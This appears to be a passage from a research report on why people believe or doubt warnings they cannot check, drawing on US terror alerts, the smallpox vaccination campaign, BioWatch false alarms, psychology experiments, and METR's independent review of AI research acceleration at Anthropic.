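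Other causes could explain much of the decline. The first orange alert came on 10 September 2002, the day before the first anniversary of the 2001 attacks, when many cities would have been on guard anyway. Extra shifts are expensive, and the federal government reimbursed only part of the cost and only in some places. Utah said it stayed at yellow for lack of specific information, which is different from disbelief. Officials may also have reasonably thought that the danger was falling as time passed without another major attack in the country. Nobody recorded what the same officials believed and spent through a series of alerts, so the anecdotes cannot show how much of the decline was a cry-wolf effect.

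Eight orange alerts in five years seem too few to have caused warning fatigue on their own. The Israeli government issued 578 specific terrorism warnings in 2005, more than one and a half a day. News media told the public where and when to be vigilant, and alert citizens stopped several suicide bombers. Israelis, like Ukrainians during the air-raid alerts, also saw attacks often enough to know that the danger was real, whereas Americans had a permanent yellow alert and no attack to compare it with.

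Shapiro and Cohen propose that the federal government should negotiate in advance with states and companies over what each of them will do at each alert level. Recipients would then know what an alert required of them and would have helped write the rules, even if the intelligence stayed secret. The proposal draws on research that found people are more willing to obey an authority if they think its procedures are fair, but Shapiro and Cohen do not report a trial of such a system.

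### The smallpox vaccination campaign

On 13 December 2002, President Bush announced that the United States would vaccinate soldiers and civilian volunteers against smallpox, a disease eradicated more than 20 years earlier. He said the government had "no information that a smallpox release is imminent", but that it was prudent to prepare in case terrorists had the virus.

The plan went much further than the warning. The first phase would vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days. The second would cover up to 10 million health workers, police officers, firefighters and others. From 2004, any member of the public who insisted on the vaccine would be able to get it.

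The fullest account of what went wrong is the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), written by a committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the civilian campaign, at the agency's request. Volunteers could look up the vaccine's risks, which were well known from decades of use. The benefit depended on how likely an attack was, and the government did not publish its assessment of that likelihood. Volunteers had only the assurances of the president and other officials, the memory of the 2001 attacks, and the approaching war with Iraq, which the administration said had biological weapons.

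The intelligence that may have prompted the policy became public only in 2004, when a Senate committee judged the evidence of smallpox virus in Iraq to be weak. The Institute of Medicine committee thought the CDC might not have received all the information. If so, the agency was asking doctors to trust a judgement that neither they nor the agency could check.

The government explained neither the threat nor its vaccination targets well. In June 2002 its expert advisers on vaccines recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people against smallpox. In October, after news reports that the White House was considering a figure of 500,000, the advisers raised their recommendation to 500,000. Their chair described this as a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, based on vaccinating about 100 people at each of some 5,100 hospitals. The advisers had a medical reason for the change, because people with smallpox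 would go to the nearest emergency department rather than a specially designated hospital. Some observers still suspected political pressure. The plan to then vaccinate 10 million people exceeded anything the advisers had recommended, and the people who had to carry it out never learned the reason.

The secrecy led doctors and hospital managers to opposite suspicions. One clinician objected that it was not enough for a president or secretary of state to say "I'm worried about this; trust me". The president of a large hospital system wondered whether officials were hiding evidence of something worse, such as a weaponised virus, but he still did not think he had enough evidence to vaccinate even a core group of 100 staff.

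A university health system decided to plan for smallpox vaccination but to vaccinate nobody until one of three things happened: a smallpox case appeared anywhere in the world, the government provided information about a serious risk, or someone found stocks of the virus outside the two official repositories. In effect, these conditions were a test of the threat, which the government's warning had not included.

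In two surveys of health workers, mostly emergency department staff, in late 2002, before the campaign began, 61% of 1,165 respondents and 73% of 1,701 said they were willing to be vaccinated. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had received the vaccine, less than 8% of the first target.

The Institute of Medicine committee thought that few people volunteered mainly because the government had never fully explained its reasons to those whose help it needed, and they remained sceptical. But vaccine side effects and the lack of compensation for people harmed by the vaccine could also have kept volunteers away. The timing of the vaccinations, which the committee recorded in detail, helps to separate these causes.

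| Period | Civilian vaccinations | Events |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks, from 24 January 2003 | 1,000 in total | No national compensation scheme |
| February and most of March 2003 | About 3,000 to 5,000 a week | Iraq war begins on 19 March |
| From the end of March 2003 | Fewer than 1,500 a week | Reports of heart attacks and heart inflammation |
| End of April 2003 | A few hundred a week | Compensation becomes law on 30 April |
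| May to July 2004 | 25 in three months | No smallpox attack has occurred |

News of heart problems drove down weekly vaccinations by at least half, and they never recovered. Two civilians and one member of the armed forces had died of heart attacks within about three weeks of vaccination. A later study found no more such deaths than expected in a group of that size, but the vaccine probably did cause heart inflammation in some people.

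But the campaign was far behind before the first reports of heart problems. At 3,000 to 5,000 vaccinations a week, it would have taken two to three years to reach the 500,000 people officials had hoped to vaccinate in 30 days. Side effects explain why the campaign stopped before reaching 40,000 people, but most of the shortfall must have had earlier causes.

The lack of compensation was probably one of them. A nurse who fell ill after vaccination might lose wages, and one who infected a patient might be sued. Unions and professional bodies complained about this from the start, and some states waited for a solution before vaccinating anyone. Vaccinations did not pick up after the compensation law passed, but compensation may still have mattered earlier, because by then volunteers were worried about heart problems and the war had progressed.

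Money and haste were also obstacles. The CDC estimated the cost at $10 to $15 per vaccination, but associations of state and local health officials later put the average at $265 and $204, respectively. In a March 2003 survey of local health agencies, 79% said that the smallpox work was harming their other preparations for bioterrorism. Part of the gap between the surveys and the turnout may also have been unrelated to the government's secrecy, because people often don't do what they say they will.

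Leaving the rationale unexplained probably made every other problem worse, although nobody has measured by how much. Under the cost-loss rule, volunteers who believed an attack was fairly likely would accept some risk of heart inflammation and some uncertainty about compensation, but those who had no idea how likely it was had little reason to accept either.

Officials then failed to update the warning. Within a few months major combat in Iraq had ended, the government had lowered the terrorism alert level, and no smallpox attack had come. In September 2003 US investigators reported that they had found no evidence of the virus in Iraq. The government neither withdrew nor repeated its assessment. The CDC had urged states to move quickly while assuring them that no attack was imminent. In November 2003 its director said that the agency had never had a vaccination programme, only a preparedness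 programme, although the official title was the National Smallpox Vaccination Program.

The committee concluded that the campaign had compromised the public health community's trust in the CDC. It based this on refusals to take part, statements by health officials, interviews and news reports, and had no measurements of trust from before and after the campaign. The case also differs from the cry-wolf fable because most of the health workers who declined did so before the warning had failed, when they could not have known whether it was right. They judged medical evidence for a living, so the problem wasn't a lack of expertise.

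### BioWatch

President Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003 as the country's first early-warning network for biological attacks. Samplers draw air through filters, which technicians in more than 30 cities collect each day. Laboratories then test the filters for the DNA of at least half a dozen germs, including those that cause anthrax and plague. If the system worked as intended, officials could hand out medicines before anyone fell ill.

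The Los Angeles Times investigation *The biodefender that cries wolf* found that federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms through 2008 and that officials had never disclosed most of them. By 2014 the total had reached 149, and none had turned out to be an attack. Nearly all the early alarms were for tularemia, or rabbit fever, which can kill but is easy to cure with prompt antibiotics. Scientists familiar with the system suspected that it was detecting harmless relatives of the tularemia bacterium, which are common in nature. The administration disbanded a group of experts that had been studying how often such germs occur naturally.

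People who received a BioWatch alarm could check it, unlike those who heard a terrorism alert or the smallpox warning. They could retest the sample, collect new ones, and ask hospitals whether anyone had the disease. Officials needed six hours to establish that an alarm was false during the 2008 Democratic convention in Denver, and a week to do so in Houston in 2003.

Health officials had to check the alarms in secret, which made the work harder. Houston's health director, Mary desVignes-Kendrick, wanted to ask hospitals detailed questions about possible cases, but DHS told her not to tell doctors and nurses what she was looking for. In September 2005, samplers on and near the National Mall in Washington gave positive results for tularemia after a weekend when tens of thousands of people had visited. Federal officials decided not to alert local doctors, for fear of causing panic. CDC scientists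 began alerting hospitals anyway six days after the first results. Many visitors had already gone home by then, but nobody fell ill.

As a result, local health officials knew about the false alarms in their cities, but most of the public did not. Members of Congress heard a much more favourable account. In early 2004, after two false alarms in Houston, the DHS official Charles McQueary told a House subcommittee, "We have yet to have our first false alarm." Another DHS official called the system "an enormous success story" in 2007. Large majorities of both parties kept voting to fund it.

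Ned Calonge, Colorado's chief medical officer until 2010, could not find any peers who believed in BioWatch. The Los Angeles Times may have spoken mainly to critics, but the contrast between local officials and legislators is what one would expect if people judge a warning system by the outcomes they can see. Local officials saw each alarm turn out to be false, while legislators heard assurances. Secrecy about the false alarms therefore helped protect the system's reputation with the legislators who funded it.

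By the 2012 investigation, state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or distributed emergency medicines because of a positive BioWatch result. The CDC, which would have to rush medicines to the site of an attack, had recently told White House aides that it would wait for further samples and analysis to confirm any alarm. Waiting would delay treatment and defeat much of the system's purpose. Federal officials had also shelved plans to put samplers in airports, because a false alarm there could empty terminals and ground flights.

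This looks like a cry-wolf effect, which BioWatch's managers feared. Jeffrey Stiefel, then its chief administrator, said in 2005 that a city that received a false report of a biological event would no longer trust the system, making it "useless".

But officials were already insisting on confirmation before BioWatch had any record of false alarms. During the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a prototype gave a positive result for anthrax in a sample from the airport, and four repeat tests were also positive. Governor Mike Leavitt had emergency crews stand by without lights or sirens and waited for a final round of tests, which came back negative about three and a half hours after the first result. Closing the airport would have disrupted the Olympics and might have stopped flights across the country, so Leavitt had good reasons to wait even without a record of false alarms.

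A poor record also did not lead officials to ignore later alarms. Before the Denver convention, a false alarm for another bacterium had badly disrupted Colorado's health department, and Calonge had little faith in the system. Even so, the department arranged a conference call with scores of officials, including some from the Secret Service and the White House. They established that hospitals had no unusual cases and that none of the state's own samplers had tested positive. They then decided to collect new samples without wearing conspicuous protective suits, which Calonge thought would have derailed the convention. Like the laboratory students who could check their alarms, these officials kept checking alarms from a source that was nearly always wrong.

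Waiting for confirmation was also reasonable given the record. If every alarm has the same chance of signalling an attack, that chance is unlikely to be above about 2% after 149 alarms without one. Under the cost-loss rule, a 2% chance could justify asking hospitals to look for cases, or even giving antibiotics to a small group of people, but not closing an airport. The low response to BioWatch is therefore poor evidence that officials had become irrationally dismissive. Waiting could still lead to deaths in a real attack, and how quickly officials would respond to one is untested.

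Local officials also had reason to doubt BioWatch because it might miss a real attack. Field tests and computer models suggested that terrorists could spread germs too thinly to trigger an alarm but thickly enough to infect thousands of people. Officials who knew this would have trusted the system less even if it had never given a false alarm.

DHS officials denied that the alarms were false, arguing that BioWatch had correctly detected an organism each time, even though no terrorist had released it. McQueary later defended his statement to Congress on these grounds, adding that a machine cannot be told to detect only germs that come from terrorists. All of the alarms were false as warnings of an attack. Some may have been correct in indicating that a dangerous germ was in the air, but those set off by the germ's harmless relatives were false in this sense too. Nobody ever established whether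 a dangerous germ or a harmless relative had set off the alarms in Houston.

A stronger defence is that there was no good alternative. Jon Krohmer, then the department's chief medical officer, told Congress in 2009 that without the detectors nobody would know about an attack until people began to fall ill. State and local officials have also found uses for the programme that do not depend on its accuracy, although a city could hold exercises and committee meetings without a network of samplers. Leavitt described the Salt Lake City alarm as a "live-fire exercise", and a former official of the DHS office that ran BioWatch, writing in The Hill, cited the local committees that oversee the programme in Seattle as an example of the office's valuable work.

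The government has tried to replace BioWatch more than once. An automated version would have cost about $3.1 billion over five years, but in tests it detected germs only at extremely high concentrations. Defense Daily's *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch* reported that the Department of Homeland Security dropped that version but remained committed to the existing network. The department later suspended work on another successor until it had assessed what the technology could do, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

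The old BioWatch system is still running in more than 30 major cities, according to Mauroni (2026) in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, which quotes a November 2026 New York Times article that found such detectors "have never been significantly updated". DHS's grant notice, *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026), offered about $10 million for some 20 awards, with applications due by May.

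It is less clear who will run BioWatch in the long term. The White House's budget request for 2027 would keep funding BioWatch and place its parent office inside the government's cybersecurity agency, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. But the White House released the request on 3 April, 27 days before the department's 2026 spending act became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reported that the act had led the department to dissolve the office and divide its staff and work among other parts of DHS.

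In September 2026, DHS science officials promised "large investments" in detecting biological threats, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. Austin, Miami and Seattle were among the possible new test sites. One official said that boxes in the New York subway each usually held about 16 detection technologies under test.

Mauroni, who has followed US biodefence for two decades, suggests that BioWatch has lasted so long because nobody wanted to close it and then be blamed for missing a real attack, even though Congress would not pay to improve it. That fear doesn't force officials to act on the alarms, so they can keep paying for a warning system that they would not follow without other evidence.

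## What makes people believe or doubt a warning they cannot check

Local officials who received a BioWatch alarm could at least retest the sample. A reader who is told, without any test results, that a new AI model might help someone make a pathogen has to judge the warning by indirect signs. These include the fact that the evidence is secret, what the speaker stands to gain, how openly the speaker admits doubt, and whether anyone independent has seen the evidence. Psychologists and political scientists have studied most of these signs in experiments, though not with warnings about AI.

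### Secrecy as a sign of quality

Withholding evidence can make people believe a claim more. In three experiments on US foreign policy, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) found in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people gave more weight to information when they thought it was or had been secret.

*how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account reposted on a discussion forum, describes the first experiment, in which 97 participants played State Department advisers and read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the United States should support each politician. The average rating was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable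 ones were secret.

In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Students who thought the National Security Council's paper had been classified rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, compared with 6.89 among those who thought it had always been public. In the third, participants read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and also thought the council's decisions wiser.

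Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, summarises why Travers and colleagues expected this. Secret information is sometimes better, people know from their own lives that secrets tend to be worth hearing, and governments behave as though secrets are valuable. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue, similarly, that hints from unnamed officials can raise support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

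These findings show that withholding evidence does not always reduce credibility. When a company says "we can't publish this", some listeners may assume that it has found something important.

However, the secrecy label in all three experiments made participants think more highly of a document they could read, whereas people who hear an AI-bio warning get the conclusion without the document. Several readers of Schneier's blog also thought the participants had been sensible, arguing that officials write internal memos to inform colleagues but may write public documents to make a good impression. This reasoning doesn't make a company's announcement more credible, because the company wrote it for the public, even if the test results behind it are secret.

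The effect may also fade. Another of Schneier's readers, who had read the full paper, said the researchers chose obscure topics so that participants would not already have opinions. Many people now have opinions about AI companies. The participants also had no record by which to judge the source and nothing to lose by trusting it. The hospital managers whom the US government asked to vaccinate staff against smallpox did have something to lose, and many wanted evidence before acting. Students and online volunteers are a poor guide to how such professionals react.

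### Blacked-out passages

People respond differently when they can see that information is missing. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) tested this with documents about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but some people believe that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

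All 2,524 participants in the first study read a short, balanced account of both explanations. One group then read three government documents that supported the official explanation. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so they looked redacted although no words were missing. A control group read old recipes instead. Everyone then rated several statements about the crash, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 6 for belief in a conspiracy.

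| Group | Average conspiracy score | Share who leaned towards a conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 18% |

Unredacted documents lowered belief in a conspiracy, but black redaction boxes cancelled about 70% of that effect, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups spent nearly five minutes on the documents, so the boxes had not simply put people off reading. The effect was also not limited to people already inclined to believe in conspiracies.

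In a second study, Nyhan and colleagues told participants that the government had redacted the documents to protect aviation safety and national security. The redacted documents still made people more suspicious than the unredacted ones did, but this time even the redacted documents lowered belief in a conspiracy compared with the recipes. The two studies suggest that publishing part of the evidence is sometimes better than publishing none, and that giving a security reason for redactions does not remove all the suspicion they cause.

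The effect was small (0.15 standard deviations), and the documents were meant to reassure people about a government already under suspicion. A redacted AI safety report could raise two kinds of doubt, as the smallpox campaign did. Some readers may suspect that the danger is worse than the company admits, and others that the evidence is weak.

The experiments on secrecy and on redaction do not necessarily conflict, because Travers and colleagues had participants read a complete document that officials had once kept from the public, while participants in Nyhan and colleagues' work thought officials were still keeping something from them.

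The reason for secrecy also matters. In the survey experiment in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more willing to accept them if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. If people judge AI companies in the same way, a company that withholds a pathogen protocol should lose less trust than one that seems to be hiding weak tests or protecting its business. But a company can claim that information is too dangerous to release when it is really hiding weak tests or protecting its business, and outsiders cannot tell.

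### Who gains from the warning

People tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read arguments, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor, about how much power the courts should have. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found much the same with speakers whose background or audience made their position unexpected. Listeners thought these speakers less biased, apparently because they could find no explanation for the position except that the facts supported it.

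An AI company that warns about its own product can seem to be arguing against its own interest, like a criminal who argues for stronger courts. It is telling customers, regulators and future litigants that it has built something dangerous. If people see the warning this way, they should find it candid and believe it more readily than the same warning from a campaigner who has always opposed AI.

But a warning can also serve the company by making its product look powerful, a possibility Jetelina raised. It can also support a case for licences or compulsory tests that a large company can afford but its smaller rivals cannot. If the warning serves the company in either way, the listener has no reason to give it extra credit for going against the company's interest.

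Everyone knew where the criminal's interests lay, but people disagree about where an AI company's interests lie, so the same warning can persuade one listener and put off another. A company may also have both motives, and a listener can't infer from either whether the danger is real. What the company gives up is better evidence of its motive. If it delays a product or turns away paying customers because of its test results, the warning is less likely to be advertising, although holding a product back can also bring a company prestige.

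Research on confessions suggests another way to seem more trustworthy without publishing dangerous details. People who admit a fault before others expose it usually keep more credibility than those who are found out. A series of six experiments found that doctors, politicians and others who confessed seemed more honest and credible, though not more expert, if they explained why they had come forward or how they had discovered the problem. This was true even when they revealed no more about what they had done.

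A developer could likewise explain what led it to test for a danger, when it noticed the result and why it decided to speak, without describing the biology. But a dangerous capability differs from wrongdoing, and this explanation would probably not help convince an audience that doubts the developer's competence.

### Admitting uncertainty

The best evidence suggests that when companies and officials admit doubt, they make a warning only slightly easier to dismiss if they state the doubt in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

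In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

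| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust. Van der Bles and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined the four online experiments. A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and barely affected trust in the source (a fall of 0.03). A verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21.

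Participants in the second experiment saw ranges half or twice as wide as the original, but did not perceive the wider ones as significantly more uncertain. They may not have known what a normal range for unemployment would be. Just adding the word "estimated" did not make readers notice any uncertainty.

The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more divisive subject in Britain. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else. This is encouraging for warnings about AI, which is also a contested subject.

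The last experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

The numerical range did not increase trust either, so van der Bles and colleagues' results support openness mainly because it reduces trust only a little. Their figures also came from official statisticians, whom few people suspect of exaggerating to impress investors, as they might suspect an AI company. The studies tested uncertainty about present facts, not forecasts, so they apply more directly to a claim about how much a model helps novices today, such as Zhang and colleagues' estimate of uplift, than to a claim about whether anyone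 will carry out an attack. For forecasts, the closer evidence is the laboratory work in which students followed weather advice more often when it came with a probability.

Openness about drawbacks can increase trust in a source while making people less likely to act on its message. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested vague and open descriptions of vaccines on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read an open description of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

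Someone who issues a warning must decide whether to admit its weaknesses, much as someone promoting a vaccine must decide whether to mention its drawbacks. If a company admits that its tests were small or that the risk is probably low, fewer people may act on that warning, but more may believe the next one. The comparison is imperfect, since a vaccine's drawbacks are a reason not to take it, while doubts about a warning are a reason not to worry.

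A loss of trust can also spread to other subjects. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainty. These explanations come from people who were already hesitant, so they can't show how much of the scepticism poor communication caused.

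People who issue AI-bio warnings can be open about uncertainty without publishing dangerous detail. A developer can state how many people took part in a test, the size of the effect, the margin of error and how likely it thinks serious harm is. An attacker could not learn from this which pathogen to choose or which step the model made easier. Main findings and limitations are already publishable under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. A developer who warns only that a model "could" provide "meaningful" help is being vague about the uncertainty as well as the biology, and the danger of publishing biological detail explains only the vagueness about biology.

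The separation is not perfect, because an attacker could learn from a precise and very large estimate of uplift that a model is worth trying. This is one argument for the provision that lets researchers publish little more than an overall risk level once a model crosses a threshold. But the developer already reveals much of the same information by announcing that the model has crossed the threshold, and a rough range would add little.

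### Confirmation by someone who has seen the evidence

Shapiro and Cohen described two ways to get people to act on an alert: sharing the evidence with them or earning their trust. Outside confirmation combines the two, because a few outsiders inspect the evidence and everyone else decides whether to trust them.

An evaluator's endorsement of a warning is stronger evidence when the evaluator is willing to disagree. Suppose a listener thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being well founded, and that an evaluator would endorse 90% of well-founded warnings and 20% of weak ones. An endorsement then raises the probability that the warning is well founded to about 82%. If the listener also thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator endorses everything, the same endorsement raises the probability only to about 61%. One public refusal would show that the evaluator does not endorse everything,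 so its later endorsements would again raise the probability from 50% to about 82%.

The most detailed recent example concerns the speed of AI research, not biology. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

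METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The measurement behind this estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

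Readers could see those numbers, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

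The arrangement therefore showed readers how much was missing, which they seldom learn from a company's own report. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers still had to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had drawn this distinction about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepted that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, Cotra wrote, nobody can tell the competent ones from those who are too friendly to the company.

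In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR is already too friendly with AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

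METR's record of disagreement is the best evidence against the charge that it approves everything. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a survey the company cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, it reviewed the company's August report on the same subject in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

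METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A company trying to advertise the power of its models would have had little reason to choose the more modest wording for the public. But this is a single case about a different risk, and a company could exaggerate one danger and play down another.

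The terms of access also affect how much readers can trust an endorsement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of a review released in October, or redacted any part of it, but did neither. When a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it has suppressed other, less favourable reviews. An evaluator can also judge a company's redactions. METR (2025) read the full text of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions "justified on balance". For a later sabotage report, METR (2026) assessed whether the company's reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced its interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. An evaluator could ask the same questions about a biological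 report, where some secrecy is clearly necessary but outsiders cannot tell how much.

For biological tests, the nearest equivalents to METR are government bodies. In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, since renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including tests in biology. Such institutes can handle dangerous or classified results. But if a developer says only that an institute has tested its model, readers don't learn what the institute concluded. The STREAM reporting standard would fix this by having the developer publish the institute's own statement. People who distrust the government would still have reason to doubt that statement, as many Americans doubted the colour-coded alerts.

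Little research has tested whether this kind of confirmation changes what people believe. A simple experiment could give people the same AI-bio warning on its own, with an evaluator's verdict, or with a verdict and some of the evidence, and compare how many in each group believe it. The reactions to METR's report are only anecdotes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding in a sentence that attributed it to "an independent monitoring group" and left out the range from 1.3 to 3. Readers who saw only that sentence had to judge the finding by METR's independence rather than by the evidence.

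On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report and the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied, broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions and calling them serious, but refused to supply the full report because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. The company had presented the redactions partly as a way to avoid speeding up its rivals, and Byrne took that as evidence of a commercial motive. Byrne did not dispute METR's findings and accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but asked for a confidential copy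 by 11 December so that the committee could judge the risks for itself.

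## How journalists and officials treat a source after a failed warning

Journalists and officials decide how widely most warnings spread and whether anyone acts on them, but researchers have seldom studied how either group reacts to a false alarm. Nearly all the experiments tested students, members of the public or people who operate equipment. *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts* (Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues) describes the same gap in research on uncertain weather forecasts. Bernfeld (2020) adds in *Obstacles to Timely EM Messaging* that many researchers have examined how warning systems detect a hazard and how the public responds, but few have examined the managers who decide whether to send the warning.

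No published study seems to have followed the same journalists or officials from a false alarm to the source's next warning. The evidence consists of a few interviews and surveys, and some historical cases in which a source was wrong and later warned again.

### The few direct studies

*Learning from journalists' experiences of the H1N1 pandemic* (Sweet, Holland and Blood, 2012) reports interviews with 24 Australian journalists who had covered the 2009 influenza pandemic. Many of their comments suggested that the pandemic had left them and their audiences more sceptical about the motives of governments, health departments and experts. Several journalists mentioned a "cry wolf" perception that could make the media and the public less receptive to warnings about later diseases.

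The journalists complained partly about secrecy. One said that when authorities are reluctant to give out basic facts, reporters distrust the facts they do get, because they suspect someone has shaped those facts to suit a communication plan. Journalists also said they trusted sources more when the sources admitted what they did not know.

The journalists gave these opinions after the event. Nobody had measured their trust beforehand or checked how they covered the next outbreak. Sweet, who conducted the interviews, had also covered the pandemic as a freelance journalist.

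The best study of officials suggests that they fear missed events much more than false alarms. Roberts and Wernstedt (2019) surveyed 316 US county emergency managers. They asked 66 to imagine having prepared for a flood that never came, and 67 to imagine having done nothing before a flood that did come. In the first group, 3% said they would be extremely concerned about their jobs, compared with 27% in the second. When asked to compare the two errors, 70% said they would dislike a failure to act more than a needless action, and 17% said the opposite.

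An official with these incentives would probably keep responding to a source that is often wrong. Mauroni similarly attributes BioWatch's survival to the fact that nobody wanted to take the blame for closing it. But the managers answered questions about a single imaginary flood, and fewer than one in five of those invited took part. Residents of a flooded county also know which official was supposed to prepare for floods, while it is much less clear who would lose a job over an attack that AI had made easier.

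Roberts and Wernstedt found that officials also consider what their peers decide. They gave managers the same forecast of a probable flood but varied what neighbouring counties had decided. 51% of managers said they were very likely to activate an expensive emergency plan when the neighbours had done so, compared with 14% when the neighbours had decided against it. An official may therefore ignore a warning because colleagues doubt it, without having formed an opinion of the source.

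Policymakers may also change their minds more slowly than students. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 participants at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them negotiators. They asked how much the world would warm by 2100, showed the participants forecasts from climate models, and asked again. Policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs, and revised their estimates less than business students who saw the same information. If policymakers are also slower to revise their trust in a source, experiments on students exaggerate how quickly ministers would lose trust after a false alarm and how quickly they would regain it.

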